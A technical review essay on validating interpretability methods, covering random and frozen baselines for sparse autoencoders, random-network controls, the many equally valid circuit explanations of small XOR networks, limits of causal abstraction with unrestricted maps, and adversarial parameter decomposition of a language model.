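Testing whether SAEs recover the right features requires data whose true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 true features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these features. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features.

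The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a method that always returns the average activation. Korznikov and colleagues compared explained variance with the share of true features that had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with some direction in the dictionary. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

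When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered three out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. In a more realistic setting, where some features were far more common than others, explained variance was about 71 per cent. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

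Reconstruction can succeed without the true features because, with 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, many different sets of 20 directions add up to nearly the same activation.

A recovery rate of 7 to 9 per cent looks somewhat bleak, but the features recovered were almost all among the most common. In the test, the most common 9 per cent of features accounted for about 59 per cent of all feature occurrences. However, researchers often train wide dictionaries to find rare features, and the autoencoders missed almost all of those.

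Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every activation. They also call this success an artefact of the simplified data, because restricted versions of TopK scored nearly as well as the full version on a real language model. This second explanation is weak because it relies on the same scores that they argue can't show whether an SAE has found the right features.

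### Freezing parts of the SAE at random values

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted ones:

- Frozen decoder: the features' directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
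- Frozen encoder: the patterns to which features respond are random, and only the thresholds and the decoder train.

A fully trained SAE should clearly beat all three baselines on any measure that shows whether an SAE has learned meaningful features. The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and dictionaries of 73,728 features. On each measure, the best baseline scored close to the trained SAE.

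| Measure | Trained | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Description quality | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Description quality is how accurately a language model can use a feature's description to predict which excerpts activate that feature. Probing takes the single feature most closely related to a concept, such as positive sentiment, and tests how well it predicts that concept in new text. The causal test edits features at the word "Paris" to make the model place the city in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The causal score is the average of success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

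The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version claims only that the standard scores can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The evidence supports this narrower claim better.

### How random the baselines are

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The 0.79 and 0.73 come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder. The next table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK with 160 active features. The rows for the limits of 0.90 and 0.95 are exceptions and come from a separate comparison.

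| Restriction | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder keeps a cosine of at least 0.80 with its start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| At least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Decoder frozen, uniformly random directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Decoder frozen, random directions matched to the data's spread | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
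| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

An edit that does nothing should get an editing score of about 0.5, because it never changes the target and always leaves the other facts alone. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that level, and the frozen decoder only about 0.06 above it. In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so baselines that nearly match them there do little or no better than an edit that does nothing.

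The soft-frozen decoder has also learned more than its name implies. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature will almost never be able to line up exactly with a given true feature, but a partial match may be enough for a successful edit.

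Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible match from 0.6 to about 0.31, but editing still scores 0.681. Fully freezing the decoder lowers the editing score to about 0.56, so much of the baseline's causal success seems to come from the small movement it is allowed. In probing, by contrast, fully frozen directions do better than slightly movable ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, a few will track any given concept by chance.

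The statistical evidence is limited because the main comparisons across sparsity levels used one seed, and the description scores come from a single run on 200 features for each SAE. In the comparisons with three seeds, the trained SAE was significantly better than the baseline in all 30 tests of reconstruction, 21 of 30 tests of probing and 20 of 30 tests of editing. Saying that the baseline "matches" the trained SAE is therefore too strong for many of these results. Even where the difference wasn't significant, there were too few seeds to conclude that the two methods are equal.

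*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much scores vary when the same SAE is tested repeatedly. For single runs of the probing test, differences below 0.035 are unreliable, so a gap between scores of 0.72 and 0.69 could be noise. A variant with 113 datasets instead of five can detect differences as small as 0.004, so it would be a better test of the frozen baselines.

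Chanin also found that probing scores on artificial data rise with dictionary quality but level off too early. Nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on the easiest version of the task, although the average match between each SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another common test measures how well deleting a few features removes an unwanted association from a classifier. On that test, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

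Short training may also help the baselines, because an ordinary SAE that stops training early may have less of an advantage over a baseline confined to the region around its start. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but SAEs from different seeds kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs. Korznikov and colleagues similarly saw reconstruction level off after 5 per cent of training, while most directions were still near their random starts.

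### Random networks and the dead salmon

Another kind of baseline trains the SAE as usual, but on an untrained network. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on ordinary language models with SAEs trained on transformers with random weights. Description scores and other measures of quality were broadly similar for the two groups across model sizes and layers.

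The scoring method may explain part of this. The forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* relays replies from several interpretability researchers who accepted the results but made this point. A random network still receives real text, and its activations depend on the most recent word. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe and predict, even if the network has computed nothing useful.

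A chess test is harder to pass this way, because a network that is given only a list of moves has to infer where the pieces are. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues used SAE features to reconstruct the board. The best SAEs scored 0.85 on a trained network and 0.01 on a random one. The features therefore captured something the network had learned, although simple classifiers trained directly on the activations scored higher, at 0.98.

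In the chess experiment, the SAEs scored 0.52 even at the first layer, where the network has little information about the board. Nearly all of this score came from pieces that had not moved from their starting squares, and it fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded those squares.

The survey also reports a causal result that favours trained dictionaries over frozen ones. The test measures whether changing a few features can reproduce the effect of patching in an activation from a prompt with a different answer. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, dictionaries with frozen random directions did worse than trained ones, even though they came close on several general scores. Korznikov and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence, and the test has a clearly specified target.

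*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) makes a general argument from such cases. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the large number of regions tested.

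Méloux and colleagues reproduced the effect with a randomly initialised copy of BERT, a language model. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether many summaries of its activations correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Several correlations were nominally significant, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes weak correlations but not the classifier's success, because even a random network can preserve information about the words it receives. That success leads to a false explanation only if someone takes it to show that the network computes sentiment.

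The paper therefore proposes comparing each finding with an explicit alternative, such as the result of running the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier reaches 82 per cent accuracy on a trained network. On 19 random copies, it averages 74 per cent and never exceeds 79. The trained network beats all 19, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if training made no difference. But the apparent effect of training shrinks from 32 points above guessing to eight points above the random networks' average. In the paper's own tests of this kind, some findings disappeared and others became much smaller.

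A network with random weights is only one possible baseline. A researcher could instead randomise a single block of layers to see whether the result depends on that block, or use a partly trained network to see what later training added. Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network a "low bar", because it shows that training mattered but not that the proposed explanation is right.

The paper traces many of the remaining problems to two situations. In underspecification, several explanations fit the same data equally well, as when different sets of directions reconstruct one activation. The paper recommends narrowing the class of acceptable explanations, for example by requiring them to be minimal. In overdetermination, several mechanisms could each produce the behaviour alone, and the paper recommends more targeted interventions. A preference for short descriptions can help with underspecification,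 but it can also lead a researcher to stop after finding one sufficient mechanism. Interventions don't remove every false positive, since random networks can pass interchange tests.

### The strength of an edit and the number of active features

Two studies from late 2026 show that details of the SAE and of the edit can change a result in the same network. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the dictionary fixed and changed only the scores assigned to its features. The new scores reconstructed the activations at least as well as the original scores did. The researchers then used each set of scores to edit Llama-3.1-8B to make it switch between "is" and "are".

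Different scores can produce a stronger edit as well as a different one, so a fair comparison has to hold strength equal. This can be done by giving both edits the same total vector length, or by making them change the model's output distribution by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. On 304 new inputs, the original edit switched the answer 175 times. With lengths matched, the alternative edit missed 11 of those switches and added one on another input. With KL divergence matched, it had the same result as the original on every input.

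The second method has an advantage because it sets the strength using the output for the input being tested. Even so, it wasn't always better. On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement. So a small difference in editing scores, such as 0.72 versus 0.73, may partly reflect how strongly each SAE's edits push the model.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For rare features, the rate fell from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent when *k*, the number of active features, rose from 32 to 128. Dictionary size made little difference. Reconstruction improved over the same range of *k*, with the squared error falling from 1.35 to 0.89 in the largest dictionary.

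The cause seems to be that scores are crowded together near the cut-off. If the last feature to qualify has a score of 0.520 and the next has 0.515, a slight change in wording can reverse their order. The share of examples with such narrow gaps rose from 10 to 54 per cent as *k* increased. Features near the cut-off were also far more likely to disappear than those well above it. This fits crowding better than the other possible explanation, that some of the lost features represented particular words and correctly switched off when those words changed.

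At seven bits per score, raising *k* from 32 to 128 in the largest dictionary (12,288 features) increases the description from about 660 to 2,630 bits per token. The SAE reconstructs the activation better at the higher *k*, but its rare features are less stable. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps active features ranked above their closest competitors on paraphrases. This raised the stability of rare features by 8.8 percentage points on new texts and left reconstruction nearly unchanged. The description length would also be nearly unchanged, because it depends only on the number of active features, the size of the dictionary and the precision of the scores.

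## Causal tests that many rival explanations pass

A random baseline shows how well an explanation can score without being right. Listing every possible explanation and counting how many pass the test is a more direct check, but it is feasible only for very small networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks that compute simple logical functions. Their main example network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is TRUE when exactly one of two inputs is TRUE.

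### Two ways to search, thousands of answers

Researchers usually look for an explanation in one of two ways. They can first find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did for indirect object identification. Or they can start with an algorithm and search the network for activations that play the roles of the algorithm's variables, as in interchange tests.

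For the first order, finding circuits before interpreting them, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR without error. Then, layer by layer, they listed the logic gates that fitted each neuron's activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

For the second order, they took two algorithms for XOR and tried to match each algorithm's intermediate steps to every group of neurons. They found 159 alignment maps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, including at least one for each algorithm.

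Widening each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations per network from 38 to 910,000 for the first search order and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of networks had exactly one alignment map, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a network of about 117,000 weights to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, each only three neurons wide, contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced the network's answers. Combining any of these with the intact earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the full network, which therefore has at least 3,209. The team counted only circuits in this larger network, not readings or alignment maps.

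### How much the explanations really disagree

Some of the variety in explanations comes from treating neurons as logic gates. In a second XOR network, one neuron is most active when both inputs are FALSE, less active when one is TRUE and least active when both are. A gate has only two output values, so the researcher has to choose a threshold for the activations. A threshold of 0.321 makes the neuron a NOR gate, which is TRUE only if both inputs are FALSE. A threshold of −0.003 makes it a NAND gate, which is TRUE unless both inputs are TRUE. Both interpretations pass the causal tests, and each allows different gates later in the network. An explanation that gave the neuron three values would avoid this choice.

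Other explanations differ only in their labels. The team tested 56 formulas on this network and found 12 perfect alignment maps, spread across four formulas. Two of the four are "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". By De Morgan's laws, these are the same calculation with TRUE and FALSE exchanged at the intermediate steps, and their maps use the same neurons. The other two formulas form a similar pair, so only six of the 12 maps are distinct. Those six still differ in which neuron they assign to a given value, and some include a redundant step.

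The tests also provide little information. XOR has four possible inputs, so its entire behaviour takes four bits to state, while picking one of the 45,702 explanations of the first network takes about 15.5. The ordinary outputs therefore can't single one out. Interventions add information, but four inputs give only 16 pairs of base and source, and each swap has only two possible results. This probably explains why larger networks have more explanations, since widening a network adds candidates but no inputs to test them on. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the effect levelled off after four gates.

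Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network's behaviour, even if others do so equally well. Another is to prefer the explanation with the fewest parts. They doubt that this is enough, because it seems odd to reject an entirely different explanation for having one extra node, and in their experiments simplicity didn't single out one explanation. They see more promise in combining several kinds of evidence and in stricter causal tests, which would require researchers to account for every part of the network and justify each omission. They also consider that a unique explanation may not exist. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

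The first response works for an engineer only if the surviving explanations have the same implications for the planned edit. Two maps that place a variable in different neurons lead to different edits, so further experiments might distinguish between them. An engineer doesn't need to choose between the formulas that differ only in their labels, because they lead to the same edits.

Stricter tests would also rule out some of the 85 circuits, which had to pass only a test of ordinary outputs. For example, a circuit would fail the completeness test from the indirect object study if the network also had a separate route to the answer.

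### A map that does the network's work

The alignment maps in the XOR study assigned neurons to variables and divided their activations into ranges. Other maps first translate all of a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps one coordinate, translates the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. The translation has to be reversible, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't limit what it can compute.

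An example adapted from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), a philosophical treatment of the theory, shows why this is a problem. The task is to say whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm calculates L (whether the left pair matches) and R (whether the right pair matches), then checks whether L equals R.

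Suppose the network stores only L and the final answer, A, and outputs A. A map can still compute R from L and A, because R is 1 exactly when L equals A.

| Step | L | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input: left pair matches, right pair doesn't | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Translate into L and R | 1 | 0 | – |
| Take L from a source whose left pair doesn't match | 0 | 0 | – |
| Translate back into L and A | 0 | – | 1 |

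The network then outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts, so the claim passes. But the network only copied A, and the map compared L with R.

### The theorem on unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this trick works almost everywhere. If the map can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then any algorithm can pass every interchange test on any network that meets five conditions:

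- Countable inputs: someone could number all the possible inputs, as is true of texts and digital images.
- No lost information: in every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- Reachable answers: in every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations makes that answer the clear winner.
- Enough room: the network can give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
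- Correct answers: the network solves the task on ordinary inputs, so it already agrees with the algorithm there.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second one, if we ignore rounding. They also tested a small trained network and found that no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activations. The third condition can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but they cite evidence that it usually holds.

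The adding network from the first section illustrates how the proof works. Suppose the network adds *b* and *c* first, but we want to make it look as if it adds *a* and *b* first. Because the activations lose no information, they identify the whole input. The map can therefore give each input a code number, say 17 for (1, 2, 3) and 402 for (4, 5, 6), and write that number into every coordinate.

Now we take (1, 2, 3) as the base and swap in the coordinate for *a+b* from (4, 5, 6). The coordinates are now 402 and 17, a mixture that no ordinary input produces, so we are free to choose which activations it maps back to. The two codes identify both inputs, so we know the algorithm would return (4+5)+3 = 12, and we choose activations that make the later layers return 12. If we do this for every mixture, the network passes every test. Activations are continuous and the inputs are countable, so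 there are always enough settings to give each mixture its own.

Geiger and colleagues point out that the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle used similar "triviality" arguments against the view that a physical system performs a computation whenever someone can map its states onto the computation's steps. Later accounts added causal requirements to block these arguments, but the theorem shows that causal requirements aren't enough if the map is unrestricted.

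### What trained maps can do

The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity to make networks agree with chosen algorithms, then scored the maps on new swaps. The simplest maps assigned individual neurons to variables. Linear maps could also rotate the activations, so a variable could correspond to a direction shared by many neurons. The non-linear maps were reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

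The first experiment used a small network trained on the task with two pairs. With linear maps, the algorithm that calculates L and R fitted the early layers well but the third layer much less well. With a non-linear map, it fitted all three layers almost perfectly. Whether the network appears to still be using L and R in the third layer therefore depends on the choice of map. The most complex maps scored over 80 per cent even on an untrained network.

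The next experiments used Pythia, a family of small language models, and a version of the indirect object task. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other person's name.

Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the algorithm could be matched to models of all four sizes tested. With non-linear maps, the match was perfect at every size when the models had random weights. After training, it was worse for the two smallest models, which still couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't guarantee the perfect match for the random models, because they don't satisfy its fifth condition.

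For the largest model, Sutter and colleagues followed the scores through training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Map | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear | rises roughly in line with the model's own accuracy; nearly perfect only after full training |
| Non-linear, one or two layers | becomes perfect as training advances |
| Non-linear, four layers | nearly perfect for much of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
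| Non-linear, eight layers | nearly perfect at every step, including before training |

Powerful maps still failed in some cases. One algorithm for the task with two pairs stores the whole first object instead of L. It scored about 50 per cent with every map, no better than guessing. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps scored over 99 per cent on those same swaps, but one trained on 1.28 million never passed 55 per cent. The map could memorise a small set but probably lacked the capacity for the complicated function in the proof.

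Geiger and colleagues cite this difficulty as a sign of how contrived the required maps are, and say that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. Such networks did fail on this algorithm, but they learned to match the other algorithms, including on random language models.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

A linear map can't perform the trick with L and A, because no weighted sum of the two gives R, which is 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ. Restricting maps to linear functions therefore rules out the simplest tricks of this kind. But the restriction is justified only if networks store the relevant variables linearly, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis.

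There is considerable evidence that neural networks store causal variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and grammar in which linear maps were enough to find causal variables. They also argue that later parts of a network can easily use information stored linearly. They know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. There are counterexamples in small networks, such as recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, which store a symbol's position in a vector's magnitude and its identity in the vector's direction. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear storage is stronger, and cite work on syntax and numbers in language models.

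The Pythia results seem to favour linear maps, since their scores followed the model's ability while the eight-layer map's did not. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may also have learned part of the task.

*Parasite Features* (2026) provides more direct evidence that linear maps can mislead. It gives conditions under which a linear map combines causally unrelated features so that they behave like the proposed variable, and shows experimentally that this happens. More flexible maps increased the risk. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, because the variable may be present in a non-linear form.

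Restricting the map to be linear is useful, but a high score still needs another check, and a low score may only mean the map was too simple.

### Testing the map on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but don't think it refutes causal abstraction. Even a contrived map gives precise control over the network, because it shows which changes will produce the results the algorithm predicts. They are therefore willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they argue that a good *explanation* should also predict what the network will do on inputs that weren't used to find the map.

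Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, and we explain this by saying that the child calculates L and R. We would then expect the child to succeed with arrows in place of faces. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too general. We can't get such predictions from the proof's map, because someone has to assign every code and every mixture individually.

Sutter and colleagues tried a version of this test on the largest Pythia model. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could reuse names from the training sentences. When the team tested with entirely different names, no map worked on the model with random weights, which exposed the earlier match as false. On the trained model, the non-linear map still matched perfectly and the linear map scored reasonably well.

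This is the best evidence for any of the replies, but it comes from one task and one size of model. Repeating the test on the trained versions of the two smallest models would be useful. They can't do the task, but they have probably learned something about names and repetition, and a powerful map might use that to produce the right answers for new names too.

Geiger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Huang and others that tested the reply using linear maps. It found that locating causal variables helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task. For example, a model that can check whether a price lies between two amounts in dollars should be able to do the same in Turkish lira if it uses the same algorithm for the new prompt.

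### Charging for the map

A third reply is to allow any map but count its complexity against the explanation. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the property itself, so a high score doesn't show that the network represents it. Some researchers responded by measuring how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels. Others reported accuracy at each level of probe complexity or used minimum description length. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved.

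Their own results for maps of one to eight layers show how accuracy varies with complexity, but they don't measure the maps in bits or propose a rate for trading accuracy against complexity. Geiger and colleagues expect compact algorithms to generalise better and cite evidence that people and neural networks learn in ways consistent with compression, but they don't test a penalty on the map either.

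The result would depend heavily on how one measures the map's complexity. In the adding network, a table of the required answer for each of the million possible swaps would take five million bits, far more than the 40 bits for *a+b+c*. But if the receiver already has the network, a short program could replace the table by identifying the two inputs from the activations, running the algorithm, and searching for activations that produce its answer. The proof's map might therefore be short when measured by program length. Counting trained parameters or computation would penalise it more reliably, but could also penalise an accurate map of a variable that the network stores in a complicated way.

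More recent work leaves the problem open. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes three partial safeguards: giving each variable its own separate set of parts, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. It leaves simplicity to future work. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several valid alignment maps can exist between the same pair of causal models.

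### Different algorithms for different inputs

A researcher can also make the algorithm more detailed instead of making the map more flexible. Pîslar and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small, which they fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10, X, Y and Z. Using linear maps, they found that the model held the three numbers separately up to layer 4 and had only the complete sum by layer 11. Between those layers, no single algorithm fitted well. The best algorithm with a partial sum, which adds X and Y first, failed on many swaps.

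An accuracy of 70 per cent, for example, is hard to interpret because the algorithm might be nearly right for every input, or exactly right for some and wrong for the rest. Pîslar and colleagues therefore allow different algorithms for different inputs. They assign any input that none of these algorithms fits to the trivial algorithm, which has no intermediate steps. They call the share of inputs assigned to the other algorithms the strength of the explanation.

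The method starts by setting a minimum accuracy. For each algorithm, it ranks the inputs by how often swaps with other inputs succeed, then adds them in that order to a group until the group's accuracy would fall below the minimum. It keeps the algorithm with the largest group, removes that group's inputs and repeats on the rest.

In the addition task, combinations covered more inputs than single algorithms when the required accuracy was between 90 and 100 per cent. In a second task, the model evaluated logical expressions such as "not (not X or Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At 100 per cent accuracy, no single algorithm in the reported comparisons covered more than half of the inputs, while two combinations covered 75 and 88 per cent. At 80 per cent accuracy, single algorithms covered every input, so combining them brought no benefit, although 80 per cent isn't a demanding standard when there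 are only two possible answers.

The combined explanations show more precisely where each algorithm works, so they are more useful than a single average. However, the method selects the groups using the same swaps that determine their accuracy, and it uses only swaps within a group. Some of the extra coverage may therefore come from selecting favourable inputs.

Strength also doesn't count the bits needed to state which inputs belong to which group. Assigning each of the 64 logical expressions to one of three algorithms could take about 101 bits, while a list of the 64 answers takes only 64. A short rule for the groups would solve this problem and could also make predictions about new inputs. Pîslar and colleagues give an invented example of such a rule, in which the size of X determines which numbers the model adds first. But their search produces lists of inputs, so someone would still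 have to find a rule that fits them.

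## A language model's weights split into parts and tested by adversarial ablation

Researchers can train an explanation to be short and causally faithful at the same time, instead of proposing one and testing it afterwards. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They split the attention and MLP weights of a small language model into about 10,000 simple parts, trained so that the model needs only about 200 of them at any point in a text.

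Sparse autoencoders describe activations, which are the results of a model's computation. The weights carry out that computation, so changing it permanently requires editing them. The *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, gives the example of weights that store the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Removing this fact from the weights should not change the model's answers to prompts that don't need it. VPD looks for pieces of the weights that can be removed in this way when a prompt doesn't need them.

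### The two earlier methods

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach as attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), based on the minimum description length principle. Each APD component was a full set of network weights, so 1,000 components needed 1,000 times the network's memory. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate which components mattered most, kept a preset number of them and trained those to reproduce the network's output. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks.

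*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, a version of APD that takes less compute and is less sensitive to its settings. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices. Each one reads a single direction in the incoming activations and writes a single direction to the output, so two lists of numbers describe it completely. SPD also learns to predict which parts each input needs, and tests the predictions by removing random amounts of the other parts. It succeeded on toy networks that APD couldn't decompose.

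Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried SPD on GPT-2 small with two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. The two sentences used 96 parts in total. Suppressing one or two parts that were active on an athlete's name made the model much less likely to give the right sport, with little effect on the other sentence. But they also found that with so few examples, most of the model's weights are unused, and training can write a new, smaller circuit into them. This circuit would reproduce the model's answers with a mechanism the model never had. To make this harder, they replaced only some of the matrices at a time, so that the new parts had to work with the remaining original matrices.

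### Four aims and five penalties

VPD trains for four properties at once.

| Aim | What training penalises | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The parts add up to the original weights | the squared size of whatever is left over | the parts could describe a different network with the same outputs |
| Each input needs few parts | the sum of the parts' importance scores | every part could count as needed on every input |
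| Any set that contains the needed parts is enough | changes in the output when the other parts are partly or wholly missing | training could invent a separate part for each input |
| Each part is simple | frequent use of the same part | one part could do several unrelated jobs |

The importance scores come from a second network, which reads the model's activations and gives every part a score *g* between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. A score of 0 means that the part is unnecessary there, and a score of 1 means that the model can't do without it. To test the scores, training multiplies each part by

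mask = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*,

where *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with a score of 1 always stays in full. A part with a score of 0 can be absent, fully present or anything in between. Whatever the values of *r*, the model should give nearly the same output distribution as the original, as measured by KL divergence.

Nobody can try every combination of values, so VPD uses two penalties for this aim, which brings the total to five. The first uses random values of *r*, as SPD did. The second searches for the most damaging values by repeatedly adjusting them in whichever direction increases the divergence. This search is the adversarial ablation in the method's name. Bushnaq and colleagues added it because random draws had missed serious faults. Without it, they could find combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts that made the output worse than random.

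Removing all the unneeded parts together would be a much weaker test, because two parts that cancel each other, like the opposing neurons in the toy model that completes prices, would both look unnecessary. VPD counts both as needed, since removing either alone changes the output.

Limiting parts to rank one helps make them simple, but some still did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activations pointed along the direction they read or against it. VPD therefore adds a penalty of about *n* × log₂(1 + *n*) for a part needed at *n* positions, which grows slightly faster than *n*. A part needed at 500 positions incurs a penalty of about 4,480, while two parts needed at 250 positions each incur about 3,990 together, so splitting a part with two jobs lowers the penalty. The logarithm also has a rough justification in terms of description length. A rounding error in a part does harm wherever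 the model needs that part, so the sender has to state frequently used parts more precisely.

### One invented part for every input

The third aim separates VPD from methods that only look for a short, accurate reconstruction. Bushnaq and colleagues explain the need for it with a spurious decomposition. For every input in the training data, someone invents a set of weights that gives exactly the right output on that input, and marks it as needed there and nowhere else. One more part, marked as never needed, is the difference between the original weights and the sum of these sets. The parts then add up to the original weights, only one is marked as needed for each input, and the reconstruction is perfect. But they can be built without looking inside the network. They amount to a lookup table and give no information about inputs outside the training data.

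For example, suppose a network has a single weight, which multiplies the input by 3, and the training data contain three inputs. The spurious decomposition has parts A, B and C, one for each input, all with the value 3. A fourth part, D, has the value −6, so the four add up to 3. The first input is 2, so the right output is 6, and only A counts as needed.

| Parts present on the first input | Total weight | Output |
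|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 |
| A, B, C and D | 3 | 6 |
| A and B | 6 | 12 |
| A, B and C | 9 | 18 |
| A and D | −3 | −6 |

The spurious decomposition passes if the test removes all the unneeded parts or none of them. It fails if the test removes only some, because B, C and D affect the output on the first input and their effects happen to cancel. The genuine decomposition has a single part with the value 3, which is needed on all three inputs, so the test has nothing to remove.

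The penalties for length favour the spurious decomposition, the lookup table. Both decompositions need one part per input, so the penalty on importance scores is the same, but the penalty on frequent use is 3 × log₂4 = 6 for the genuine decomposition and 3 × log₂2 = 3 for the lookup table. Only the causal requirement rules out the lookup table.

The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts is enough for one input and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Without this property, accurate explanations of a thousand separate inputs might not combine into an explanation of the model.

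It should also stop VPD from splitting one mechanism into ever narrower pieces when given more parts. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the training with half, twice and four times as many parts available. In every run, the model used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts, counting those needed at least once in a million tokens. With transcoders, a rival method, the number of features used grew almost in proportion to the number available.

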